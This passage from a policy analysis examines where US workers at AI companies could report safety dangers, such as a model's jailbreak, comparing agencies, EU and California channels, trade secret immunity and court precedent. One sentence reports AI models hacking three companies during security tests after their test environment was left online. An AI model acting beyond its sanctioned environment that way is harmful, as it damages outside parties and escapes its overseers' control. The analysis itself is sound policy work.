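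Since the August date, a worker should have protection, even without proof, if she has reasonable grounds to believe that her information is true and may show a violation. A worker who reports a danger but doesn't suspect a violation may have no protection.

### The evaluator in Paris

If the evaluator worked in her company's Paris office and the company sold the model in Europe, she would have a better chance of identifying a rule the company had broken than she would in San Francisco. The AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, broadly the most capable ones, to assess and mitigate those risks, as CADE's *European Commission introduces new channels for reporting AI Act violations* explains. If her managers read her results and released the model without fixing the jailbreak, she could reasonably argue that they had failed to mitigate a serious risk.

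A whistleblower should still be protected if the AI Office disagrees with her, as long as her suspicion was reasonable. But the Directive could leave her unprotected if the model isn't one that the Act treats as having systemic risk. In that case, even if she sent in a frightening transcript, the office could reply within 14 working days that it can't handle her report.

An evaluator in San Francisco could also use the EU tool, which AIWI confirms is open to people outside Europe. But she would not get the EU's protection from retaliation, and SB 53 doesn't list foreign regulators among the recipients of protected reports. She would be relying on anonymity, which is hard to keep if only six people ran the tests. AIWI suggests that a separate report to the SEC might protect her if the company had misled its shareholders.

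### Between hotline and office

The European Union has an online tool for receiving reports, attached to a designated office. California has a referral hotline at one agency and a channel for reporting incidents at another.

| Function | California Attorney General | California OES | EU AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Receive | Employees' reports, including through a general hotline | Incidents from developers and the public, and large developers' risk summaries | Insiders' reports through a dedicated inbox |
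| Assess | No express duty under SB 53 | Must review developers' incident reports | Decides whether it can handle the report |
| Refer | Must refer hotline calls | May pass reports on | Sends cases outside its remit to national channels |
| Investigate or enforce | Can sue over SB 53 violations | No clear power to make a company change course | Can investigate AI Act violations |
| Answer the sender | No duty under SB 53 | No duty under SB 53 | Promises a receipt and feedback |

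The EU design is closer to what the Institute for Law & AI proposed for Congress, because reports go to staff at the regulator that can act on them. But according to AIWI, the AI Office adopted the Directive's standards voluntarily, so future leadership might be able to weaken its confidentiality rules without lawmakers' approval.

### Evidence of use

There is no public data on how many reports either system has received, how many were serious, or whether any changed what a company did. When the EU tool opened, AIWI said that it could not verify the protections in practice and that the AI Office had yet to prove it could enforce the rules. Nothing published since settles either point.

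From 1 January 2027, California's Attorney General must produce an annual report on disclosures from covered employees, and OES must produce one on critical safety incidents. Both reports, which should provide the state's first figures, go to the Legislature and the Governor with the information anonymised and aggregated.

The Attorney General's report will cover only disclosures that the office has reviewed. It will leave out warnings that employees sent only to the FBI or to their own companies, and reports from workers who don't count as covered employees. A total of zero would therefore be hard to interpret, because it could mean either that no covered employee saw anything alarming or that the office hadn't yet reviewed a report made to the hotline.

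## Which agency should receive reports about AI risk?

The EU put its inbox for reports in an office that already enforced rules for advanced AI models. The United States has no such office, so Congress would have to choose an agency whose main job is something else or create a new one.

In 2025 the Institute for Law & AI suggested that workers' reports go to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that controls exports of sensitive technology, if the Trump administration kept some form of President Biden's reporting requirements for AI developers. Biden had ordered the largest developers to tell the government about their training runs and safety tests, and BIS was to collect that information. The Institute thought whichever agency collected it would be the natural place for workers' reports too.

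Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day back in office, in January 2025, before BIS had finalized its proposed rule for quarterly reports. *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026) describes Trump's own order, signed in June 2026. It asks developers to submit advanced models for government review up to 30 days before releasing them to "trusted partners", but they may refuse. The Treasury Department, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) must work out how to test the models. BIS therefore lacks the regular flow of developers' reports that would have made it the obvious choice.

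### Four tests, and why they conflict

An agency that receives the evaluator's test results should have the technical expertise to understand them, the systems to keep them secret, and the power to act on them. It should also be independent enough of both AI companies and politicians to have no reason to suppress them.

It's hard to find all four in one agency. Most people who can interpret a biosecurity evaluation work for an AI developer, recently did, or might want to. An agency can hire some of them and draw on others' expertise through partnerships, but then it depends on the goodwill of the companies that whistleblowers complain about.

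An agency that can stop the release of a model worth billions of dollars has a different problem, because the White House will want a say in how it uses that power. An intelligence agency could store a working jailbreak very safely, but secrecy might prevent it from telling the evaluator what it had done, and few outsiders could check whether it had done anything.

### BIS and the June export controls

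BIS, which administers export controls, has the most power to act on a report. In June 2026, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, reportedly told Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent about a jailbreak in Anthropic's model Fable 5. Officials asked Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 and another model, Mythos 5. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused, arguing that a "narrow potential jailbreak" did not justify pulling them. The administration then put both models under export controls. Anthropic could not block only foreign users in real time, so it withdrew both models from the public everywhere.

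This case resembles the evaluator's. Someone warned the government about a jailbreak, and the model was off the market within weeks. But the warning reached the right people because the head of Amazon could speak to a cabinet secretary.

The episode gives less reason for confidence in the government's expertise. White House officials first said they would let the models return only if Anthropic guaranteed that nobody could get around the safeguards on any of its frontier models. Security experts said such a guarantee might be impossible. The Commerce Department lifted the last of the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic said it had blocked the jailbreak. An agency that understood AI as poorly as the SEC understood Madoff's trading could overreact to a minor flaw or ignore a serious one.

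The department's independence is in dispute too. According to a New York Times investigation that Lau and colleagues summarise, Commerce agents spent months investigating whether the data centre company Megaspeed had smuggled chips it bought from Nvidia, until Nvidia's lawyers contacted them. The case then went to the Justice Department. A Commerce spokesman said the department had followed proper procedure. House Democrats are separately investigating whether Nvidia holdings associated with Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's family influenced his decisions. None of this proves that anyone did Nvidia a favour, but it might well make a worker at another large technology company hesitate to give BIS her name.

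### S. 1473, a whistleblower programme for chips

BIS may still get a whistleblower programme, though one for export controls. On 20 May 2026 the Senate passed S. 1473, the Stop Stealing our Chips Act, by unanimous consent. The bill would reward people who report violations, especially the smuggling of advanced AI chips.

The text in the Congressional Record sets out the intake process in more detail than any of the AI safety bills. Within 120 days of enactment, the Commerce Department would have to open a secure online portal. People could also report anonymously, including through a lawyer. The department would have 60 days to decide whether a report was credible and, if so, to open a formal investigation. It would have to update the whistleblower within 90 days of the report and at least every 90 days after that, but could leave out anything that might compromise an investigation. The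 bill that Senators Mike Rounds and Mark Warner introduced in 2025 provided for updates every 30 days, according to Dakota War College's *Rounds Introduces Legislation to Prevent Smuggling of American AI Chips into China*.

Whistleblowers whose original information led to a fine could receive 10% to 30% of the money collected, as at the SEC. They would have to submit the information under penalty of perjury and might have to reveal their identity to be paid. The department could bar anyone who had sent several reports it found not credible.

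Unlike the rail statute, which protects only a whistleblower's name, the bill would also stop the department from disclosing any information that "could reasonably be expected to reveal the identity" of a whistleblower, with exceptions for legal proceedings and for sharing with other authorities. It would exempt that information from freedom of information requests as well.

The bill has not become law. CongressDocket, a bill tracker, shows that the House received it on 21 May and held it at the desk, so no committee had taken it up. Nothing suggests that it has moved since. It has support in the House, where the leaders of both parties on the China committee co-sponsored a companion bill (Edwards, 2025, *Bipartisan House Bill Seeks to Strengthen AI Chip Export Control Enforcement*). But Lau and colleagues don't list S. 1473 among the chip bills that lawmakers were trying to add to the annual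 defence bill in November, and it will expire in January unless it passes by then.

### Could the same machinery take safety reports?

A secure portal, a deadline for judging credibility, regular updates and a broad duty to protect identity would be just as useful for AI safety. The Senate has already accepted these provisions without objection, and a drafter could copy them almost word for word.

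The subject would have to change, because S. 1473 covers only possible violations of export law. The evaluator's jailbreak breaks no export rule. (There was a brief exception in June. A worker who knew that Anthropic was still serving foreign users while the controls were in force would have had a violation to report.)

The rewards would work poorly for reports of risk, because a warning like the evaluator's would produce no fine to share with her. It would also bring no money into the programme's fund, which would use fines to pay for both awards and the review of reports. An office that depended on such a fund would have a financial reason to prioritise reports of chip smuggling over reports of a dangerous model that broke no law.

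BIS would also need different staff, because an agent who can trace chips through shell companies may not know how to assess a transcript about pathogens. S. 1473 would let the department share confidential information with law enforcement, national security agencies, regulators, self-regulatory bodies and foreign police. That makes sense for smuggling, which crosses borders, but if a report contained a working jailbreak, sharing it that widely could be dangerous.

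### CAISI

CAISI, also in the Commerce Department, probably has the best relevant expertise of any civilian agency, because it tests frontier models for safety. But unlike BIS, it has no power to make a company do anything.

CAISI tests AI models through partnerships with their developers, which creates a conflict of interest. If it embarrassed a company by acting on a worker's report, that company might share less with it later. The Great American AI Act draft would fund CAISI partly through fees on large developers, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan. Developers would find it harder to withdraw compulsory fees than voluntary cooperation, but the Commerce Secretary would still appoint CAISI's director.

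CAISI's leadership has been unstable. *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that CAISI's director, Chris Fall, left after three months. Arvind Raman, who runs CAISI's parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), took over as acting director. A whistleblower might need to stay in touch with an office for a year or more, and would want its promises of confidentiality to hold even if the person who made them leaves.

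### Labor, Justice and CISA

The Labor Department is the weakest candidate to receive safety reports, although S. 1792 would rightly give it retaliation complaints. Its investigators' expertise is in employment law. The Great American AI Act draft would let the department hire up to 20 AI experts, but they would study AI's effects on jobs. If the department received both safety reports and retaliation complaints, workers might also assume that a complaint about being fired would lead someone to examine the model.

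The Justice Department is much better equipped to handle secret information and has much more enforcement power. The FBI handles classified material every day and has specialists in biological weapons, so an agent there could probably find a colleague who understood the evaluator's transcript. The department can also obtain warrants and prosecute crimes.

But prosecutors need a crime or civil violation, and the release of her company's model was neither. California's Attorney General has the same difficulty. The president can also fire the U.S. Attorney General, which matters if the company is close to the White House or in a dispute with it. The Justice Department would be a good place to report that a company had lied to investigators or that someone was stealing model weights, but it would be poorly suited to judging whether a lawful release is dangerous.

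CISA, part of Homeland Security, helps companies and public services defend their computers. It would be a sensible place for the evaluator's colleague to report that outsiders could copy the model's weights. It already funds and manages systems for reporting software flaws and cyberattacks, and the June order gives it a role in testing advanced models. It looks less suitable for the evaluator's own report. *Message Incoming*, a proposal published by the Federation of American Scientists (Croxton, Robusto et al., 2024), found no reason to believe that CISA had the expertise to deal with chemical, biological or nuclear threats.

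The administration has since put CISA to work on another AI project, Gold Eagle. This Treasury-led clearinghouse helps agencies and companies fix software flaws that advanced AI models discover. A warning that a model itself is dangerous would be outside its scope.

### An inspector general

Inspectors general have hotlines, investigators and long experience protecting sources. They are also more independent of their department's head than an ordinary office is, though less so since President Trump dismissed about 17 of them in January 2025.

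The main problem with sending reports to an inspector general is jurisdiction. An inspector general examines a department's own programmes, employees and contractors. The Commerce Department's inspector general could not order a private AI company to hand over test results merely because the company's model was dangerous.

An inspector general would be more useful for handling complaints about whichever office received the report. If CAISI left the evaluator's warning unread, the Commerce Department's inspector general could find out why, as the SEC's inspector general did when that agency failed to act on warnings about Bernard Madoff. That investigation began after Madoff's clients had already lost their money, so an inspector general reviewing a neglected AI warning would have to act much faster.

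### NASA's reporting system for pilots

Each of these candidates has weak powers or may not be independent. But aviation has a reporting channel whose lack of power is an advantage.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) can suspend a pilot's licence, so pilots have good reason not to report their mistakes to it. Soon after setting up a safety reporting programme in 1975, the FAA concluded that pilots would be more candid with someone else and asked NASA to receive the reports. NASA, which has expertise in aviation but no power to punish pilots for how they fly, has run the Aviation Safety Reporting System since 1976.

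Suppose a pilot misreads an instruction and descends too low. She sends NASA an account, with her name and contact details on a separate strip. An analyst may call her with questions. NASA then returns the strip, stamped with the date, as proof that she reported, and keeps no record of who she is. Analysts remove the names of people and companies, and delete dates and other details that could identify her or make them less specific, before adding the account to a public database. If they spot an urgent hazard, they alert the FAA without naming her.

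In return, the FAA promises not to use the report against her. It will also normally waive the penalty for the mistake if it was inadvertent, she reported it within ten days and the agency has not found her in violation in the previous five years. Pilots, controllers, mechanics and cabin crew now send in roughly 100,000 reports a year, hundreds of times as many as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission receives, although aviation has far more workers.

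The promise doesn't cover reports of accidents or crimes, which NASA refers to the authorities with the names still attached. The FAA also won't waive the penalty for a deliberate violation.

Those limits make sense because the system relies on reports from people who made the mistake themselves, or who at least have nothing to fear from its discovery. They know what happened and will explain it if nobody punishes them. The remedy is usually general, such as a clearer chart or a warning to other crews, so the reporter's identity and airline don't matter.

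The evaluator's report depends on those details. Her managers made a deliberate choice and don't want to explain it. If an analyst removed the names of the company and the model, the report would contain only a warning that some model helps people make biological weapons. If the analyst left the names in, the company could probably work out who had sent the report. NASA also can't call a pilot again after returning her identification strip, but an investigator might need the evaluator's help for months.

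The waiver would also give people in AI less reason to report. Pilots report partly to protect their licences, but few federal rules apply to frontier developers, so the government has few penalties to waive.

Still, some AI reports would suit this model well. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its models had hacked three companies during security tests, after a "misunderstanding" with a testing partner left the test environment connected to the internet. An engineer who noticed a mistake like that early, perhaps her own, could describe it to a neutral body without naming her employer, and other developers could check their own test environments the next day.

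### An incident hub at NIST

Croxton and colleagues wanted Congress to build something similar for AI. They proposed a voluntary AI Incident Reporting Hub, probably at NIST, which would accept reports from companies, researchers and the public. They chose NIST for much the same reason that the FAA chose NASA. NIST works closely with the industry but doesn't regulate it, and it already runs a national database of software vulnerabilities.

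The hub would cover hazards, including a model's dangerous capabilities, as well as harm that had already happened. This would help the evaluator, whose results don't describe an incident in the usual sense. The form would allow a lot of detail but require very little, and she could reveal her identity only to the hub's staff. The staff could follow up on credible threats and share them with the leaders of the Commerce, Homeland Security and Defense departments.

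Companies that contributed might get earlier or fuller access to the hub's data. This is a good substitute for the FAA's waiver because it gives a developer a reason to report even if it has no penalty to avoid. The proposal estimates the cost at $10 million to $25 million a year, a quarter or less of what the Great American AI Act draft would authorise for CAISI.

The hub would face a conflict when a company and its own worker both report to it. Croxton and colleagues want to minimise retribution against organisations that disclose incidents voluntarily, and they explicitly contrast this with whistleblower cases. The staff would therefore have to treat a company's account leniently and a worker's account of the same model as possible evidence against the company. If they passed the evaluator's report to the Justice Department, her employer might stop sending its own reports. If they withheld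 it to keep the company's trust, she would have been better off reporting to the FBI.

Separate queues, with different promises to each group, would help. The hub would also need a rule for handling conflicts between the two accounts, and the proposal doesn't include one. The same question could come up under Warner's Secure AI Development Act, which would create a voluntary system for reporting AI safety incidents.

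### What the White House has built instead

In July 2026, Bloomberg reported that the administration was considering an independent regulator for AI models, designed with industry input and modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). FINRA is a private body, funded by stockbrokers, that polices them under the SEC's supervision. An AI version could afford to hire experts and would be somewhat harder for a president to control, but the evaluator would be reporting her employer to an organisation it helped to fund.

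A whistleblower who reports to a private regulator might also take a legal risk. As the Institute explains, the federal immunity for disclosing trade secrets applies when the disclosure is to a government official or a lawyer. A private regulator's staff are not clearly either, so Congress would need to name the regulator in the law.

The administration has not created that regulator. In October, Trump set up a Super Intelligence Force led by Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence. ("Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI.) The Force will review how the government hears about breaches, hacks and other incidents, and recommend improvements under existing legal powers, according to Cybernews' *Trump announces “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI*. It reports to the president and his chief of staff.

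Stan (2026) reports in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* that Emil Michael, an under secretary at the Pentagon, will build a reporting system to give the government early warning of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks. The evaluator's results would fit that description, but the system is for AI companies. The Force's leaders warned companies that they would not tolerate "delayed notification", but did not discuss new laws or rules at their first official meeting. The Force's 120 days end in February 2027.

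The Force has also met the companies that signed Trump's voluntary safety accord. The White House announced deadlines for them to hire external auditors and convene independent board committees, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). None of the deadlines concerns reports from workers.

Michael's system could become the government's main source of information about AI failures before Congress has chosen who should receive workers' reports. Congress would then be tempted to let workers report through it too. The Pentagon is good at keeping secrets and has plenty of technical staff. The House's version of the annual defence bill would also give it an AI incident reporting programme with whistleblower protections, presumably for systems the department itself uses.

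But the Pentagon also buys AI from these companies, and it has been in a dispute with Anthropic. An Anthropic employee might fear that officials would use her report as leverage in that dispute, while an employee of a favoured supplier might fear that officials would ignore her report.

### A new body, or a home for reports now

Congress could instead create an independent commission with its own experts, secure computers and power to demand documents. On paper, this option does best on all four tests, but it would take years to build and could easily draw a presidential veto. Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, sees some signs that protections for AI whistleblowers could win supermajorities in both chambers, but the president opposes binding AI regulation, and overriding a veto takes 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House. Writing the commission's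 independence into law may not protect it either, as the firing of the Special Counsel showed.

Until such a body exists, CAISI looks like the least bad recipient for a report like the evaluator's, because an agency has to understand her transcript before it can act on it, and CAISI's staff are the most likely to do so. To make up for CAISI's weaknesses, Congress would need to let it send urgent cases straight to BIS or the Justice Department, and let workers complain to the Commerce Department's inspector general if it failed to act on a report. CAISI and BIS answer to the same Secretary, so this arrangement offers little protection against political pressure from the top, which is a good reason to keep Congress among the lawful recipients.

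| Candidate | Technical expertise | Secure handling | Power to act | Independence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BIS | Strong on exports, weak on AI safety | Good | Strong where export controls apply | Doubtful: under the Commerce Secretary, with disputed contacts with Nvidia |
| CAISI | Probably the best civilian option | Fair, would need investment | None of its own | Doubtful: relies on developers and the Commerce Secretary |
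| Labor Department | Weak | Fair | Only over retaliation | Fair from AI companies, weak from politics |
| Justice Department | Some, in the FBI | Very good | Strong if someone has broken the law | Fair from companies, weak from politics |
| CISA | Strong on cybersecurity, weak on biology | Good | Limited | Fair from companies, weak from politics |
| Inspector general | Weak | Good | Can investigate its own department, not AI companies | Better than an ordinary office, but a president can fire the holder |
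| New independent body | As good as its budget allows | Good, if Congress pays for it | Whatever Congress grants | Potentially the best, if its legal protections hold |

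## Should legal protection depend on using the official channel?

If Congress chose CAISI to receive AI workers' reports, it would still have to decide whether to protect an evaluator who tells someone else. CAISI would be an exclusive channel if the law protected her only for reporting there. If the law also protected her for telling her manager or a senator, CAISI would just be the obvious place to start.

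The Institute for Law & AI raises exclusivity as something Congress could offer AI companies that worry about their secrets. It doesn't say that every AI whistleblower law should work this way.

### The bargain with industry

A report may contain trade secrets, such as a developer's model weights or training methods. A trade secret is information that a company takes reasonable steps to keep secret and that has economic value because it is secret. The Institute warns that if a law protected every disclosure about frontier models, a company could get a rival's secrets just by hiring one of its employees. Developers would have less reason to pay for research. Such a law could also endanger the public if it protected someone who published details that helped criminals or foreign governments reproduce a dangerous capability. The evaluator's transcript contains such details, even if a court would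 not treat all of it as a trade secret.

The next premise is that a secure office leaks less than the alternatives. A few trained people with well-protected computers should be better at keeping a jailbreak secret than the staff of 535 members of Congress.

If both premises hold, a company has much less to fear from a law that protects many kinds of report, as long as they all go to the secure office. Congress could then protect any report of a "substantial and specific" danger. SB 53 takes the opposite approach. It permits reports to several recipients but covers only a short list of catastrophes. The Institute gives the example of a model that, after a little jailbreaking, explains how to build conventional explosives and use them in terrorist attacks. SB 53 probably wouldn't protect a worker who reported this danger, because its weapons category doesn't include conventional explosives.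 The bargain would protect her if she reported it to the secure office.

The first premise is sound. The second depends on how well the office protects its files, and an office holding every reported jailbreak would be an attractive target for hackers.

The political part of the bargain is the hardest to judge. Developers have lobbied against whistleblower laws on trade secret grounds, so an exclusive channel might soften their opposition. But the Institute observes that these laws have been less controversial than expected, even among industry figures who usually oppose regulation. S. 1792 has no exclusive channel and still attracted sponsors from both parties. It hasn't passed, though nobody has shown that an exclusive channel would win it more votes.

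The argument also doesn't justify denying protection to a worker who tells her own manager. The manager is already entitled to know the company's test results, so nothing leaks. Congress can also keep secrets out of the newspapers without an exclusive channel, by leaving journalists off the list of recipients, as S. 1792 does. The argument therefore applies only to reports made to Congress or to agencies other than the chosen one.

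### The trade secret immunity and its gap

Congress dealt with a version of this problem in 2016, when it passed the Defend Trade Secrets Act, which lets companies sue in federal court over stolen trade secrets. Late in the process, the drafters added immunity for whistleblowers so that employers could not "bully" them with lawsuits for trade secret theft, according to the law firm Troutman.

The immunity in the U.S. Code's *Economic espionage* provisions applies to both federal and state trade secret law. It covers contractors and consultants as well as employees. A worker may disclose a secret to a federal, state or local official, or to an attorney, if she does so in confidence and "solely for the purpose of reporting or investigating a suspected violation of law".

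Before 2016, the federal exception for reports to government applied only if the agency had "lawful authority with respect to that violation". Congress dropped that condition, so an engineer who suspects her employer of breaking export rules no longer loses the exception by writing to the wrong agency. Congress protected companies' secrets by requiring confidentiality, but let workers report to any official. This is a useful precedent for anyone who opposes an exclusive channel.

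The second condition is a problem for the evaluator because she wants to report a danger and doesn't know of any law the company broke by releasing the model. If she sends her test results to CAISI and the company sues her, the immunity may not apply. The word "suspected" helps a little, since she doesn't have to be right. Her lawyer could look for a law that the company might have broken, perhaps by misleading its customers about safety. But the word "solely" makes that risky if her real purpose is to warn the government about biological weapons.

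*Gaps and Disparities in Whistleblower Law*, from the House of Representatives' Office of the Whistleblower Ombuds, advises people to consult a whistleblower attorney before they come forward. Even that is awkward, because the immunity for telling an attorney also requires a suspected violation. A cautious evaluator would therefore describe the transcript to her lawyer without handing it over.

If the company fired her and she sued, she could file the transcript with the court under seal. But the provision that lets a fired whistleblower share secrets with her attorney for the lawsuit applies only if she had reported a suspected violation. If Congress passed S. 1792 without changing this provision, she could have a good claim but some trouble preparing it with her attorney.

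Prison is a much smaller risk than a civil lawsuit, which could be ruinously expensive for an evaluator even if she won. The crime of trade secret theft carries up to ten years in prison, but prosecutors must show that the person intended to convert the secret to the economic benefit of someone other than its owner. An evaluator who only wants to warn the government has no such intent.

The immunity also doesn't cover how a worker obtained the information. The evaluator ran the tests, so she saw the results legitimately. A colleague who broke into a restricted folder to copy them could still face liability for the break-in.

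Congress could close the gap by extending the immunity to confidential reports of substantial and specific dangers. Ganz and Koch want broader immunity, covering civil and criminal liability for every disclosure that a whistleblower law protects. Either change would remove a serious obstacle without requiring an exclusive channel.

### Digital Realty v. Somers

Securities law has a nearly exclusive reporting channel, and a Supreme Court case shows how a worker who goes to his managers first can be left without legal protection.

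Paul Somers worked for Digital Realty Trust, a real estate company. According to SCOTUSblog's *Opinion analysis*, he complained to senior managers that his supervisor had removed internal controls, which would have broken the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. He had not told the SEC when the company fired him in 2014, and he alleged retaliation.

Somers could have used Sarbanes-Oxley, which protects internal reports and reports to Congress, but he had only 180 days to file a complaint under it. He sued seven months after the alleged retaliation, under the newer Dodd-Frank Act of 2010. The Congressional Research Service describes Dodd-Frank's protections as more generous.

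His case depended on a definition. Dodd-Frank defines a whistleblower as someone who gives information about a securities violation "to the Commission", meaning the SEC. It also forbids retaliation against a whistleblower for various acts, including, by cross-reference to Sarbanes-Oxley, telling a manager or a member of Congress. If the definition applies throughout, a worker who tells only a manager or a member of Congress is not a whistleblower.

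Federal appeals courts had disagreed about whether whistleblowers had to report to the SEC to be protected. Goodwin's *U.S. Supreme Court Restricts Reach of Dodd-Frank Whistleblower Protections* (2018) recounts that one court required a report to the SEC in 2013 and another protected internal whistleblowers in 2015. Somers won in the lower courts, but the Supreme Court ruled against him 9–0 in February 2018. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg wrote that courts could not "dispense with the condition — tell the SEC — Congress imposed", as Courthouse News reported.

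Somers and the Justice Department had argued that this reading would make a company's liability depend on chance. If two workers gave a manager the same warning and were fired on the same day, only the one who had also told the SEC could sue under Dodd-Frank. The Court replied that this result fits a law meant to get people to report to the SEC. It added that auditors and lawyers, whose duties may require them to report internally, would also be protected if they told the SEC before the retaliation.

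That answer does little for someone whose employer acts quickly. If the law protected only reports made through the official AI channel, an evaluator who gave her test results to her supervisor, as her job requires, would have no claim under the new law if the company fired her that afternoon. Such a law would exclude nearly all "duty speech", meaning disclosures that are part of a worker's normal duties. Ganz and Koch ask legislators to protect duty speech because safety researchers and evaluators raise concerns this way all the time.

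Many workers would be in this position. The law firm Morrison & Foerster said that most whistleblower reports came from people who had reported only internally. That claim isn't specific to AI companies, but AI researchers probably also raise some problems with their managers before calling the government.

The rule has the clear merit of pushing information towards the regulator, since a worker with a good lawyer will now tell the SEC early. But the company may get less chance to fix the problem first. Insurance Journal's *Supreme Court, 9-0, Denies Bid to Expand Whistleblower Protections* (2018) warned that the ruling could discourage employees from trying to resolve complaints in-house. AI companies that want an exclusive channel to keep their secrets from spreading should consider that it would also give every worried employee a reason to contact the government before speaking to her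 manager.

Somers had another possible remedy under a different law, but he missed the deadline. An AI worker might have no other law to turn to. If Congress does create an exclusive channel, it should at least protect internal reports separately. The Court noted that Dodd-Frank's consumer finance provisions protect a much broader group, so Congress can write a wider rule when it wants to.

### If the channel fails

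An exclusive channel also makes each weakness of the office more dangerous. The office may be slow, a president can fire its head, and a government shutdown can leave nobody to read the reports. In any of these cases, the evaluator has to keep waiting or report elsewhere without legal protection.

CAISI has ties to developers and to the Commerce Secretary, so an evaluator at a company on good terms with the administration might reasonably doubt that CAISI would pursue her report.

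Congress needs sources of its own for the same reason. Its members would fund the office and write the laws it applies, but they would learn little from the office's statistics about good warnings that staff had dismissed. The whistleblower is the person most likely to know about such a mistake. Under an exclusive channel, her employer could lawfully fire her for telling a Senate committee that the office had ignored her.

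Companies can fairly object that Congress leaks, but that is a reason to control what the evaluator sends to Congress, not to fire her for writing to it. Members compete for attention, and the Constitution protects them from lawsuits over what they say in debate. A senator who wanted to embarrass a company could read its test results aloud on the Senate floor.

### Securing the information

A whistleblower can send a warning and the technical detail behind it to different people. A senator doesn't need to see the prompts that made a model fail a biosecurity test to ask why the company released it. Only the people who will test the prompts need to receive them.

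Bullock and Arnold argued for a California hotline or office partly because it would handle reports securely. This would assure companies that the government was treating their information properly and reduce the risk of leaks to competitors. The two did not ask for the channel to be exclusive. Most of the benefit comes from how the office stores and shares reports, so Congress could get it without denying legal protection to people who report elsewhere.

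The basic precaution is need-to-know access, meaning staff can open a file only if their work requires it. For the evaluator's report, an intake officer might see a short description, while two or three biosecurity specialists could open the transcript on a computer with no internet connection. The system should record everyone who opens the file. If the office referred the case to the FBI, it could send the description first, then send the prompts only to an agent who needed them.

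The public could also request reports under the Freedom of Information Act, which already lets agencies withhold trade secrets and confidential commercial information. That probably covers much of what worries companies. But a working jailbreak is dangerous for reasons that have little to do with commerce, so Congress should explicitly exempt hazardous technical details. California's SB 53 exempts covered employees' reports from the state's public-records law altogether. That protects secrets better, but an equally broad federal exemption could also hide the office's own failures. It would be better to exempt the contents of reports and have the office publish how many it receives and what happens to them.

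Classified material requires stricter rules. The evaluator's results would not normally be classified, because a private company produced them for its own purposes, but they might be classified if she had worked with the National Security Agency on a government test. She could then report them only to people cleared to read them, so CAISI would need cleared staff and approved computers. She would also need a secure way to report to Congress. Federal law already lets intelligence employees take urgent concerns to the congressional intelligence committees through an inspector general, and an AI law could let cleared workers at AI companies do the same.

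Under export controls, sharing controlled technology with a foreign citizen can count as an export even if both people are in California, so an office that received such material would have to check which of its staff were allowed to see it. Workers also shouldn't send controlled details to the EU's inbox without a licence. A worker who used that inbox would lack the trade secret immunity, which covers only disclosures to American officials and attorneys.

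The U.S. Senate bill, S. 1792, has no rules on storage, trade secrets or classified material. Congress would have to add them whether or not it made the channel exclusive.

### When the office does not answer

Suppose the evaluator gives her results to her supervisor on Monday and reports to the new office on Tuesday. The office sends her a case number and then nothing for three months, while the model stays on sale. She considers writing to a Senate committee and, if that fails, talking to a newspaper.

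The table shows whether the law would protect her under six designs, assuming that each one covers dangers that break no law.

| Design | Telling her supervisor | Writing to the committee | Talking to the newspaper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exclusive office | No | No | No |
| Default office, with S. 1792's other recipients still open | Yes | Yes | No |
| Lawful dangers protected only at the office, violations protected more widely | No | No | No |
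| Equal protection for all official and internal routes, wider trade secret immunity only at the office | Yes | Yes, if she leaves out the technical details | No |
| Office, Congress and company only | Yes | Yes | No |
| Open routes, plus public disclosure as a last resort | Yes | Yes | Probably |

If the law protected only reports made through the official channel, her report on Tuesday would still be protected after she wrote to the committee, but the letter could weaken her case. Under the usual federal test, she has to show that a protected report contributed to her dismissal. The company can still win if it shows by clear and convincing evidence that it would have fired her without that report. If it could lawfully fire her for writing to the Senate, it might use the letter as that evidence.

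A default office avoids this problem. The government would advertise it, and most workers would probably use it because it was the easiest to find, but nobody would lose protection by choosing another lawful recipient. The drawback, which companies fear, is that the worker might attach the transcript to her letter to the committee, and an aide might forward it.

As a compromise, Congress could give wider protection to reports made at the office. In the simplest version, it would protect reports of lawbreaking made to any official, but reports of lawful dangers only if they were made to the office. A colleague who had found a violation could then report it to any official, but the office would be an exclusive channel for the evaluator, who has only a lawful danger to report and would be protected nowhere else.

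A better compromise would vary the trade secret immunity instead. Congress would protect an employee's job equally whether she told the office, a committee or her supervisor, but would extend the immunity for technical documents about dangers that break no law only to reports made to the office. She could then tell the committee that her company had released a model that failed a biosecurity test, and that CAISI had not replied in three months. She could include the case number so that committee staff could request the file from CAISI. This would give companies most of what the Institute's bargain offers, and still let her complain if the office doesn't respond. Distinguishing a warning from a technical detail would take some care, but the office could publish examples.

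Congress could also protect only reports made to the office, Congress or the company itself. That would work for the evaluator in this case. But a worker who called the FBI because she thought a danger was urgent would lose protection, and companies would probably gain little from that, since the FBI is better at keeping secrets than Congress.

None of these designs would protect a worker who went to a newspaper. Gitau and colleagues propose changing S. 1792 to protect her if any of three conditions is met: she has already reported through internal or external channels and nobody has taken adequate action within a reasonable period; she reasonably believes that the danger is imminent and serious; or she reasonably believes that reporting would be futile, or would lead to retaliation or the concealment of evidence. These conditions are similar to those in the EU's Whistleblower Directive.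 The proposal excludes classified information.

They argue that the current bill makes a worker choose between official channels that may have failed and going public without any legal protection. They also present public disclosure as a less burdensome alternative to regulation, because companies could innovate freely if insiders could alert the public when risks arose.

Ganz and Koch, who wrote that proposal with two others, took the opposite position in their best-practice guide the same month. They accept that international best practice protects public disclosure in cases of grave danger or persistent neglect, but don't recommend this protection for the United States because it would be unprecedented there. The proposal recommends the protection despite acknowledging the lack of precedent, and neither document explains why they differ.

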